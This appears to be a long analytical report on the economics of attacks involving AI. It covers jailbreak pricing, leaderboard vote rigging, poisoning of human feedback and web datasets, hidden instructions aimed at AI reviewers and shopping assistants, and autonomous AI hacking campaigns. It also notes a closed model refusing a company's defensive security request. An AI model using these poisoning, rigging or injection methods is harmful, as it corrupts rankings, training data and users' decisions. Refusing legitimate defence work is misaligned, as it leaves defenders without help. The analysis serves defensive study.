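Suppose a fraudster wants help with malicious software, and a universal jailbreak would bring him $2,000 over all its uses, after his other expenses. He would buy one at $206 for Grok 4.5 or $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not at $14,200. If jailbreaks for every provider's models cost that much, he would give up jailbreaking altogether, though he might still turn to an open-weight model that doesn't need a jailbreak.

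Suppose someone wants a biological weapon, would pay $1 million for success, and gains as much from the model as the trial's central estimate suggests. His V is $21,000. A price of $200 would deter neither him nor the fraudster, and $14,200 would deter only the fraudster. A price of $50,000 would deter both, but not a weapon-seeker who would pay $10 million for success, whose V is about $211,000. Some attackers, such as terrorist groups, want the damage itself, so a defender can't assume that W is small.

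FAR.AI's random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, so the weapon-seeker might have to pay well over $14,200. He also risks prison, and a monitoring system that alerts the police may worry him more than the cost. The cheapest chemical-weapons jailbreak cost $102, but its value is harder to guess because Hong and colleagues' trial covered only biology.

The losses differ even more than the gains. If the fraudster costs his victims five times what he earns, deterring him saves them $10,000. If the weapon would do $10 billion of damage, raising the chance of success by 2.1 percentage points adds about $210 million to the expected loss, though the attacker would have paid at most $21,000 for that increase.

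## Experiments on reward signals, ratings and recommendations: small outlays, uneven effects

A jailbreak gives one person an answer that the developer wanted to withhold, whereas manipulated ratings change how other people judge a model, or change the model itself for everyone who uses it. Researchers have estimated how much effort it takes to manipulate ratings, and sometimes the price, but they have much less evidence about what the attacker gains and what everyone else loses.

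### Votes on a public leaderboard

The best-studied target is the chatbot leaderboard that began as Chatbot Arena, became LMArena and is now Arena. It converts votes between pairs of unnamed models into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that voters prefer model A to model B with probability

e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the two models' scores. The site picks the scores that best fit all the votes together.

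The site hides the models' names until people have voted, so that nobody can vote for a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that this gives little protection, because models answer the same question in recognisably different ways. With well-chosen questions, a simple program that counts words could identify most of the models they tested more than 95% of the time.

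They then simulated an attack on a copy of about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted only when he recognised the model he wanted to promote. He needed between 322 and 1,236 votes to raise a model by one place within the top five, and between 126 and 213 near the bottom of the table, where models have fewer votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, about 0.2% of the total.

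But the site chooses which models to show, so this attacker has to go through many comparisons that don't include his model. Those 3,127 votes took 206,000 interactions, or about 66 per vote.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid most of the waiting. Because the site fits all the scores together, a vote between two other models also affects the target's position. If the target is just behind model B, a vote for C over B lowers B's score and helps the target overtake it. In a simulation where the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 new votes raised the target by about four places on average if he voted only on comparisons that included the target, and by about ten if he voted on every comparison. In a harder test, with 25 models and about 23,000 existing votes, the attacker had to guess identities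 from the answers. The target rose about five places if he could see the voting history and about three if he could see only the public scores.

Recognising models has also become easier. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a detector to tell a model's answers from close imitations. In their simulations, the attacker needed about 19% fewer interactions with it than with earlier detectors. Voting against competitors as well as for the target cut the number by about 70%. If the same 70% reduction applied to Huang and colleagues' attack, the 206,000 interactions would fall to about 62,000.

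An attacker may be able to raise a model's ranking without voting dishonestly. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) worked with about 100,000 votes on 55 models. For each model, they looked for the language in which it did best against its rivals, then added more comparisons in that language with the same honest results. Extra questions in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. They also added copies of other models that the target usually beats and its rivals usually lose to. Each method raised some models by up to 15 places, and the two together raised one by 45.

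All of these results come from simulations, because the researchers didn't want to corrupt the real rankings. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to rig the rankings.

### What defences add to the bill

Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

C = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector.

N is the number of interactions, m is the number one account can make before the site stops it, and the brackets round up to a whole number of accounts. The other terms are the prices of an account, an interaction and the detector, which is the program that recognises the target. Without defences, a single account is enough and each interaction costs almost nothing, so the only significant expense is the detector. It cost at most $440 (200 questions at $2.20 each, mostly for collecting answers from 30 models).

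Each defence raises one of these terms. Identity checks make accounts more expensive. Rate limits and detecting suspicious users lower m, so the attacker needs more accounts. A CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, adds to the cost of each interaction. The site can also ignore questions it has seen before, which forces Huang and colleagues' attacker to train a new detector every time, for $2.20.

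For the other prices, suppose that a verified account costs $5 and allows 20 interactions, and that a CAPTCHA-solving service charges 0.3 cents.

| Defence | Fifth to fourth place | Fifth to first place | Price per vote, fifth to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $440 | $440 | $0.14 |
| CAPTCHA for each interaction | $494 | $1,058 | $0.34 |
| Verified accounts with a limit | $4,940 | $51,940 | $17 |
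| New question for each interaction | $39,600 | $453,200 | $145 |

Rigging is unprofitable when its cost, C, exceeds the gain, V. If first place would bring a company $1 million in extra profit, none of these defences would deter it. To deter the company, each account would have to cost about $97 if it allowed 20 interactions, but $49 would be enough if better detection stopped accounts after 10.

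People also bet on which company will lead the leaderboard on a given date, so an attacker can profit without having a model of his own. But a gambler who stands to win $10,000 is easier to deter, because if accounts cost $5 each, he would have to spend about $11,700 to lift even the second-placed model to first.

The defence in the table that costs attackers the most is also the least secure, because it assumes they need a new detector for every question. Min and colleagues' detector also worked on questions it hadn't seen in training. On real answers from the site, it identified 22 to 30 of 30 answers for each of three models. If one detector works for every question, the rule adds almost nothing to the attacker's costs, which could fall from $453,200 to a few hundred dollars.

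Attackers can also evade detection. The site can look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's, but an attacker can consult the public rankings and vote as most people would whenever his target doesn't appear. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly inaccurate scores to catch people who do this, though that would also mislead honest readers. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, an attacker who voted normally about 20% of the time reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of his gain in rank. A filter that discarded unlikely votes reduced the target's rise from about ten places to six or seven.

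LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, last updated in May 2025, lists a CAPTCHA for every chat and vote, daily limits per IP address, detection of malicious users, and a delay before publication so that staff can deal with problems. But another rule makes rigging easier. The site shows a new model five times as often as an ordinary one until it has 3,000 votes, so someone promoting a new model needs only about a fifth as many interactions for each vote. If 300 of those 3,000 votes were false, they would make up a tenth of the model's record.

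Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs to move a model up a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, as Budish's rule for blockchains would suggest. In their experiment with 100,000 votes, fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes were enough to raise a model two or three places. The main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the same share would be up to 100,000. The coding and search leaderboards are closer in size to the one in the experiment, so they are easier targets.

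They also tested a scoring rule that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this rule, the largest rise achieved by adding copies of other models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The rule therefore limits the worst cases without making ordinary manipulation less effective.

### What a false ranking costs other people

Arena's paid evaluation service earns revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). If a scandal over an attack drove away 5% of that business, Arena would lose $5 million a year, while the attacker might have spent only a few thousand dollars.

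How much the leaderboard's readers lose depends on how far apart the models really are. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can change which models come top on several leaderboards. If the leading models are that close, someone who picks the second-best because of false votes loses very little. A rise of 15 places is more misleading, since people may then pay for a model that is clearly worse. The competitor that loses first place may lose about as much in sales as the attacker gains. So, apart from the damage to Arena, r could be fairly low for a small change at the top.

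Companies can also pursue a higher rank without false votes. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also said it was adding the downloadable version and changing its policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). By April 2026, Arena had a rule that it would remove a model from the leaderboard, pending a new evaluation, if the released version differed from the one tested. Such a rule does little to raise the attacker's costs, but it lowers V because a company that gets caught loses the rank.

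### Ratings that change the model

Unlike a false vote on a leaderboard, a false rating can change a model if the developer trains on it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an early version of this threat. Their attack used a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, as a universal jailbreak. Researchers in this period usually assumed that attackers had some control over the training data, which ordinary users don't have.

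The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) has much less power. He can only write prompts and rate the model's own answers. He gets the model to choose at random between a normal answer and the one he wants, then gives the latter a good rating. The developer later trains on his ratings along with those of other users.

Most of the experiments used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the standard set-up, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. One aim was to make the model believe in an invented animal. Before training, the model chose the false statement about the animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training with the best version of the attack, it did so in 65%. A test of general knowledge showed almost no change, so a developer who relied on such tests would probably miss the problem.

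The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 2,000 malicious examples out of 5,000, it didn't repeat the false facts. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it did so 16% of the time. An attacker who could write training examples directly got the false claim into 93% of open-ended answers with only 200 examples. Outsiders who can only submit ratings therefore need far more malicious examples to plant a false fact.

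It gave less protection against insecure code. With 200 malicious examples, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

The attack's success also depended on the training method. The figures so far come from KTO, which learns from separate approvals and disapprovals. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the attack produced the false claim in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The paper describes the two methods' results as comparable, but 11% is far below the 65% found with KTO.

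An outsider could easily supply a few hundred ratings. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports that 84.2% of surveyed ChatGPT users had submitted feedback at some point. If each rating takes a minute and the attacker values his time at $20 an hour, 200 ratings cost him about $67. But he can't know whether the developer will train on them. Hillel and colleagues also note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

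It is also unclear how the cost of an attack grows with the amount of honest feedback. In an experiment with false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before the attack and 73% of the time after 100 malicious examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, not their share. They suggest this is because ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and so doesn't counteract the false claim. On a leaderboard, by contrast, honest votes for the same models directly offset the false ones.

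Suppose a company trains on 10 million ratings. An attacker who needs to supply 1% of them must provide 100,000, at a cost of about $33,000, while one who needs only 100 would spend about $33. The experiments support the lower figure, but they used only 10,000 ordinary examples, far fewer than a large company would have, and the pattern may not hold at a thousand times that scale.

### Buying part of a dataset

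An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data before anyone rates the model. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimated that about $60 could have poisoned a tiny share of such a dataset. The researchers also checked whether anyone was already doing this and found that nobody was.

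Even one ten-thousandth of a billion images is 100,000 images. Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and others which found that the success of poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples rather than their share of the training data. If so, a larger dataset doesn't necessarily protect a developer. But $60 buys only the chance to insert data. The attacker still has to make the developer's model learn something useful to him, which may be much harder.

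### Recommendations and reviews

Shopping assistants and AI reviewers of scientific papers are vulnerable because they read text supplied by people with a stake in the result. A seller can add wording to a product page that steers an assistant towards the product, and an author can hide an instruction in a paper that human readers won't notice but an AI reviewer might follow. Neither needs extra accounts or thousands of votes, so C may be little more than the time it takes to find wording that works.

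Suppose a seller spends $500 finding wording that gets an assistant to recommend his product, and gains 1,000 sales at a profit of $10 each. His gain, V, is $10,000. If each buyer ends up with a product worth $20 less to them than the one an honest assistant would have recommended, buyers lose $20,000. The ratio of other people's losses to his gain, r, is then at least 2, and higher if we also count the profits other sellers lost. Making the wording harder to find deters him only if it raises his costs twentyfold, to $10,000. The assistant's owner might do better to remove sellers who get caught, which reduces V.

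An author's gain is harder to estimate in money because it depends on how much one more publication helps his career. If the conference accepts a fixed number of papers, another author loses a place. The hidden instruction helps the author much less when a human editor also reads the paper, because a good AI review then no longer guarantees acceptance.

### When a profit-seeker stops

An attacker's aim can limit how much he manipulates the proxy. Someone who wants first place on a leaderboard has little reason to continue once he has it, except to keep new honest votes from displacing him. An author who wants his paper accepted stops when the conference accepts it. But a seller who manipulates an assistant's recommendations profits from every further sale, so he continues until buyers stop trusting the assistant or its owner catches him.

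Some damage remains after the attacker stops. Votes against competitors also distort the rankings of models the attacker had no interest in. Fleisig and colleagues point out that if researchers later reuse the leaderboard's questions to test new models, a large number of questions that suit one model will also favour others like it. LMArena publishes its voting data and shares some of it with developers who want to improve their models, so false votes could end up in training data.

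The side damage could be greatest when an attack makes a model suggest insecure code. The attacker might want only one company's data, but the developer gives the same model to everyone, so every programmer who accepts its suggestions gets weaker code, whether or not the attacker ever exploits it.

The table compares the outlays. "No estimate" means that none of these studies measured the amount. The prices of ratings assume that each rating takes one minute of work paid at $20 an hour.

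| Case | Attacker's outlay | Attacker's gain | Loss to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth to first place on a simulated leaderboard, no defences | $440 | No estimate | No estimate |
| The same, with a new question and detector each time | $453,200 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Two or three places on a leaderboard with 100,000 votes | Under 2,000 votes; no price | No estimate | No estimate |
| False financial news in a small model | 100 ratings, about $33 | No estimate | False answer chosen 73% of the time, up from 34%; no estimate in money |
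| Insecure code from a small model | 200 ratings, about $67 | No estimate | Insecure code in 60% of open-ended answers; no estimate in money |
| A tiny share of a web-scale dataset | About $60 | No estimate | No estimate |

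## Measurements of automated attacks: what happens when attacking gets cheap

The experiments on leaderboards and ratings needed little money, but someone with the right skills had to design each attack. AI agents can now do much of that work. Researchers' best estimates of what this costs are for break-ins to ordinary software, so most of the evidence is about those attacks.

### Small targets and tailored attacks

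Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a simple formula for a criminal who wants money:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit.

The product in brackets is V and the last term is C, so the attack pays when V exceeds C. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Suppose an attacker makes $1 per user, and the exploit costs $20,000 for the smaller program and $100,000 for the larger one. The attacker loses $10,000 on the smaller program and nets $9.9 million on the larger one. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software, even though obscure programs are usually easier to break.

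They also treat all their victims alike. Ransomware encrypts everybody's files because nearly everybody wants them back. One victim might pay far more to keep a particular email private, but finding that email among a million people's correspondence would take too much work.

Carlini and colleagues argue that language models change both calculations. A model that reads code cheaply lowers C, perhaps below the $10,000 that the obscure program is worth, and a model that reads each victim's files raises the profit per victim. Mistakes matter less than in most jobs. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the revenue.

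Carlini and colleagues tested the idea with the models of early 2025. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each and had it look for flaws. It reported 54, of which the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, including three of high severity. The run cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw, so an attacker would have to make at least 9 cents from every user to cover the model's fees. Checking all 54 reports would cost another $5,400, twenty times the fees, if each took an hour at $100 an hour. The researchers thought such attacks were unlikely to be profitable, since companies with millions of users offer an average reward of only about $500 for a flaw of this type.

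To test tailored attacks, the researchers searched half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional tool found about 300 passwords for $1.50, and a little under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct, but cheap models cost $60 to $100 for the whole archive. The extra cost is worth it if a password is worth more than about 40 cents. A stronger model also worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use. But running that model on the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars.

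Another search was even less economical. The team looked through a million images from the web, at about a cent each, and found 12 that contained sensitive financial information, at a cost of more than $800 per sensitive image. The most promising margin came from a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as malicious code inside a customer's online banking session and filled in a $500 transfer in 18 clicks and entries, for about $3. The real bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient, so the theft would have failed there.

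Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that several of these attacks cost too much in May 2025. They expected prices to fall, and pointed out that one small model already found passwords better than the original GPT-4 had, at a hundredth of the price. They also wrote that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, but this changed within a year.

### A hundred times as many victims

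Suppose the number of targets worth at least x dollars to an attacker is 10,000,000/x. Then 1,000 targets are worth at least $10,000 each, and 100,000 are worth at least $100 each. Every victim also pays $5,000 to clean up, however little the attacker takes. If attackers hit every target worth at least the cost of attacking it, the totals are as follows.

| Cost per target | Victims | Attackers' spending | Attackers' takings | Clean-up costs |
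|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1,000 | $10 million | $75 million | $5 million |
| $1,000 | 10,000 | $10 million | $98 million | $50 million |
| $100 | 100,000 | $10 million | $121 million | $500 million |

(The takings assume that the most valuable target is worth $10 million, the second $5 million, the third $3.3 million and so on.)

When attacks become 100 times cheaper, clean-up costs rise a hundredfold, while the attackers' takings rise by about 60% and their spending doesn't change. Spending stays constant only because of this particular spread of values, and it would rise if there were relatively more small targets. The spending cap still holds for every attack in the table, but it doesn't limit the figures in the last column. For the least valuable victims in the bottom row, the attacker gains $100 and the victim pays $5,000, so r is at least 50.

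In the earlier algebra, which has one target, cheaper attacks raise the expected loss towards a maximum of L. With many targets, the total loss keeps growing as attacks get cheaper, until attackers run out of profitable targets.

The result depends on the assumption that the clean-up cost is fixed. If cleaning up cost each victim half of what the attacker took, the total would rise only from $37 million to $60 million. Real clean-up costs probably lie between these two cases. A small firm has fewer machines to restore than a large one, but it still has to pay somebody to investigate, change its passwords and perhaps notify its customers.

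Cheap attacks also weaken Herley's argument that most people are safe because attackers can't tell who is worth attacking. If each attempt costs a hundredth as much, the attacker can afford a hundred times as many failures. In Herley's example, the attacker picks victims by a sign that must be 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. With the cheaper attacks, it would have to be only about five times as common, so a test as accurate as a mammogram would be good enough.

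### What an automated break-in costs

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the hardest of these networks, with no human help, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for a takeover was $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

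This test was harder than most because the institute's specialists had reviewed the network's design for security and had not deliberately added a vulnerability. But it was easier than a real attack because the institute switched off the models' safeguards against helping hackers, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

An outsider would first have to defeat the safeguards, but he could spread that cost over many targets. If a jailbreak cost $20,000 and lasted long enough to attack 1,000 networks, it would add $20 per network to the $168. If the provider closed his accounts after ten networks, it would add $2,000 per network. Catching him quickly would protect far more small firms than making the jailbreak slightly more expensive.

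The absence of defenders may matter more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a security company, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all the tests of network attacks and of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of evading detection, the newer model scored 52% and the older one 51%. GPT-6 Astra's attacks also failed against fully hardened targets. So attacking a firm that watches its network closely may cost much more than $168, though few small firms can afford such monitoring.

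Restricting the strongest models may not keep attacks expensive for long. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consultancy had the models try to break into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. Adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap between Mythos and the weaker models.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals already use AI agents to automate attacks. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from late September 2026. They got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions about tactics, and a successful break-in typically took about 23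 hours. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who watched the campaign through a control panel the hacker left exposed, estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of model time.

That is roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per success. Hiring a human expert to probe a company's website for a day would cost far more than $4. The estimate covers only the model fees, though, and nobody knows what the hacker earned. Deere said it had no sign of access to sensitive information, and another victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the hacked site held only product support information. Some of the break-ins may have been worth nothing to the hacker, but they still cost the victims money. If each of 100 companies spent $5,000 on investigation and repairs, the total would be $500,000, a hundred times what the hacker paid in model fees.

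Other campaigns did produce something to sell. The same report describes a spree, documented by the Israeli firm Gambit Security, in which AI agents helped breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. In October, an automated attack on the coding platform OpenCode reached the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some users lost as much as $1,700.

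Not every criminal gains so much from AI. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* quotes an estimate by Gambit's Eyal Sela that an AI coding tool made one group 30 to 50% faster. If labour were the group's only expense, that would cut the cost of an attack by between a quarter and a third. In the table's example, a one-third cut from $10,000 would raise the number of victims from 1,000 to 1,500, a serious increase but far less than a hundredfold. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, reports that the security firm reached a similar view in June, finding that AI was making attacks cheaper and faster without fundamentally changing how intruders work. The autumn campaigns came later and relied far less on people, so that finding may already be out of date.

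### Finding the flaw is only part of the bill

A headline price can also leave out most of the work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the cost of dealing with a software flaw into stages: identifying possible flaws, checking which are real, showing that a real one matters, preparing a repair, and reviewing and releasing it. Language models have made it very cheap to identify possible flaws, but the cost of the other stages has not fallen as much.

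Their main example is a flaw that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found in the OpenBSD operating system. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and all 1,000 runs in the campaign cost just under $20,000. The campaign produced "several dozen" findings. If that means between 24 and 48, the average cost per finding was at most about $417 to $833, not counting the cost of checking it.

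Checking is expensive because many reports are wrong. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to 112 reports about the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 of them as security flaws. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour spent half an hour to two hours on each report, checking would add between $255 and $2,545 to the cost of finding each genuine flaw. They stress that this is an illustration and that Mozilla's actual costs are not public.

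An attacker who finds a flaw must still turn it into a working attack. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws and got two crude exploits, at about $2,000 each, which worked only in a test version with some of the browser's protections removed. In 2024 a broker advertised up to $3 million for an attack on Google's Chrome browser, but that is a very different product, because the broker's customers want an attack that works reliably on an ordinary, fully protected browser and that nobody else has.

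Suppose an attack costs $10,000 per target: $1,000 to find a flaw, $4,000 to build an exploit and $5,000 to turn access into money. If AI makes finding flaws 100 times cheaper and changes nothing else, the total falls only to $9,010. In the many-targets example, the number of victims then rises from 1,000 to about 1,110. Reaching 100,000 would require every stage to become much cheaper. Carlini and colleagues' work on tailored blackmail and automated bank transfers therefore matters as much as their search for flaws. For the same reason, the autumn campaigns, in which agents did both the searching and the breaking in, are more worrying than the OpenBSD result.

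Attackers can also break in without finding new flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's figures for 2025, in which attackers exploited a flaw to get in in 20% of breaches, abused passwords or other credentials in 22% and used phishing in 16%. Someone who can buy a stolen password for $10 gains nothing when the price of finding a flaw falls from $10,000 to $100. Pesoli and colleagues also cite the firm VulnCheck, which by the end of 2025 had confirmed attacks on only about 1% of the flaws published that year. So attackers were still leaving nearly all known flaws alone, as Allodi and colleagues had found more than a decade earlier. These figures predate the strongest hacking models.

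### Why the best exploits cost more than ever

The highest advertised prices for exploits have risen, though they might be expected to fall if AI makes attacks cheap. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek puts the top price at $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and between $7 million and $9 million now. Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it benefits if people believe that finding them remains valuable.

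His explanation is still plausible. If everyone asks the same few models to search the same code, everyone finds the same flaws, and vendors soon repair them. A flaw is worth millions only while very few people know about it. Better tools therefore make easily found flaws worthless and leave the hard ones scarcer. Pesoli and colleagues add that phones and browsers have become harder to break, which also raises prices.

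Yet the $9 million price of an attack on a modern smartphone has little bearing on a small manufacturer's website. Vlcek accepts that it has become easy to find shallow flaws in code that nobody had examined closely, and to find exploits for published flaws. Cheap attacks have become cheaper even as expensive ones have become more expensive, and most of the 100,000 victims in the example are at the cheap end of the market.

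The price of an exploit also puts a lower limit on V, because a rational buyer who pays $9 million expects to gain more than that. Vlcek goes further and treats the price as a very conservative estimate of what defenders stand to lose. This is reasonable when r is above one, as it is for most computer crime, but it doesn't show how large the losses could be. He mentions the 2023 attacks through MOVEit, a file transfer program, where an ordinary kind of flaw led to billions of dollars in losses.

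### Defenders have the same tools

Defenders can use the same models to search for flaws, and they have the advantage of full source code, a set of tests, and the ability to release a fix that protects every user at once. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified in one version of Firefox, 180 of them high-severity. In April 2026, it fixed 423 security flaws from all sources. An attacker who had planned to use one of these flaws has to find another.

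In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a defender needs to find flaws 100 times as fast when attacks become 100 times cheaper. If searching for flaws also becomes 100 times cheaper for the defender, the faster rate costs no more than the old one did. Equal progress on both sides could therefore leave a well-run company no worse off, provided it repairs flaws as fast as it finds them.

Pesoli and colleagues think repairs are now the bottleneck. Volunteers maintain much of the software that large companies rely on, and even a false report can take them hours to check. Mozilla could handle hundreds of genuine flaws because it already had systems for testing, sorting and releasing fixes. Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies that search open-source software for flaws check their own findings and supply a tested repair, so that volunteers get fewer but more useful reports.

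The problem is worst for obscure programs that are worth attacking only when attacks are cheap. When Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of the vulnerable browser extensions, only one replied, and that developer fixed the flaw. A defender's AI can find a flaw in an abandoned extension for $90, but with no one to fix it, the finding helps only attackers.

### What carries over to AI proxies

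Some AI proxies are also obscure targets. Suppose 5,000 small online shops use AI assistants, and a seller could make an extra $30 at each by adapting his product page to that shop's assistant. Working out the right wording by hand would cost much more than $30 per shop. An agent that did it for $5 per shop would earn him $125,000 after expenses. No single shop would lose enough to justify hiring a specialist, so the few companies that supply the assistants would have to provide the defence.

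Jailbreaking often lacks the later stages that keep software attacks expensive. Someone testing a jailbreak sees at once whether the model has answered, and a second model can grade thousands of answers. Mozilla's experts, by contrast, had to investigate each report. An attacker who wants only the forbidden answer also has nothing more to build or sell once they have it. So when searching for jailbreaks gets cheaper, the total cost of a jailbreak falls almost in proportion.

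Leaderboards that require verified accounts are better protected against cheaper attacks. Moving a model from fifth to first place under that defence would cost $51,940, of which $51,500 is for accounts. An agent that did all the other work for free would save the attacker less than 1%. Defences that require something other than computing or skilled work, such as proof of identity or a deposit, should hold up best as AI improves. They fail if AI also learns to fake the proof.

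A safeguard may also be harder to repair than a program. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, then run a test to confirm that the old exploit no longer works. A model has no single line to fix when a jailbreak succeeds. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier ones, but blocking one wording doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse another.

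Retraining makes jailbreaks less likely to succeed but does not stop them all. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average to get one request through, instead of two or three. That would raise the cost of a successful attack nearly fivefold, but a hundredfold fall in the price of an attempt would more than cancel the increase. OpenAI also watches for suspicious behaviour across conversations and makes the model stricter with accounts that it considers risky, so an attacker who keeps trying may lose his account.

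Unlike most software repairs, a stricter filter also turns away people with good reasons to ask. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first asked a closed model for help with its defence, and the model refused, as Forlini recounts. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI now gives verified security workers fuller access to its models' hacking abilities, so it can refuse unverified users more often without leaving defenders worse equipped than attackers.

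## Case reports: attackers who do not seek profit

Schechter and Smith calculated what an exploit is worth to a thief, but left out terrorists and competitors. Terrorists lose money on nearly every attack, and a company that sabotages a rival may not steal anything. Both gain from the damage itself, so a defender who counts only what could be stolen will underestimate what an exploit is worth to these attackers.

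Terrorists, like thieves, can spread the cost of one exploit over many victims. But they probably think they have less to lose if the police catch them, partly because of their motives and partly because they often live in another jurisdiction. In the earlier example, an exploit was worth $45,000 to a thief who took $1,000 from each victim. Suppose a terrorist takes nothing, but values doing $20,000 of damage to each victim as much as $2,000 in cash, and doesn't care about punishment. The same exploit is then worth $100,000 to him.

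A competitor usually wants to harm one firm, so he has less interest in spreading the cost of an attack over many victims. Schechter and Smith expect him to look for mistakes in how that firm set up and combined its systems. An ordinary thief would ignore such mistakes because he couldn't use them anywhere else.

### The September 2001 attacks

Anderson and colleagues cite an extreme gap between the cost of an attack and the cost of its consequences. According to the 9/11 Commission, al-Qaeda spent at most $500,000 on the September 2001 attacks. By 2008, according to another estimate, the United States had spent over $3 trillion on defence and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, or more than $6 million for every dollar the attackers spent.

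Much of this was the American government's choice. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. At an illustrative $5 million per life, the deaths alone were a loss of about $15 billion, or about 30,000 times what the attackers spent. The later spending was 200 times that loss, and it included the invasion of Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks. Anderson and colleagues use the case to show that it is possible to spend too much on defence. They cite the criminologists' idea of a "signal crime", whose symbolism makes the public demand action, to explain why governments spend such different amounts on preventing deaths from terrorism, road accidents and domestic violence.

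Still, a defender can't leave his own reaction out of L, because some attackers aim to provoke it. In a video released in 2004, Osama bin Laden boasted that every dollar al-Qaeda spent had cost America a million. When an attacker wants an expensive response, spending less on it reduces both the defender's loss and the attacker's gain.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a collection of websites that republish pro-Russian news and have almost no readers. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that Tigerweb, a company in Crimea, runs more than 150 of these sites in over 80 languages. Software automatically translates and publishes articles from Russian state media and posts from Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project estimates that the network publishes at least 3 million articles a year.

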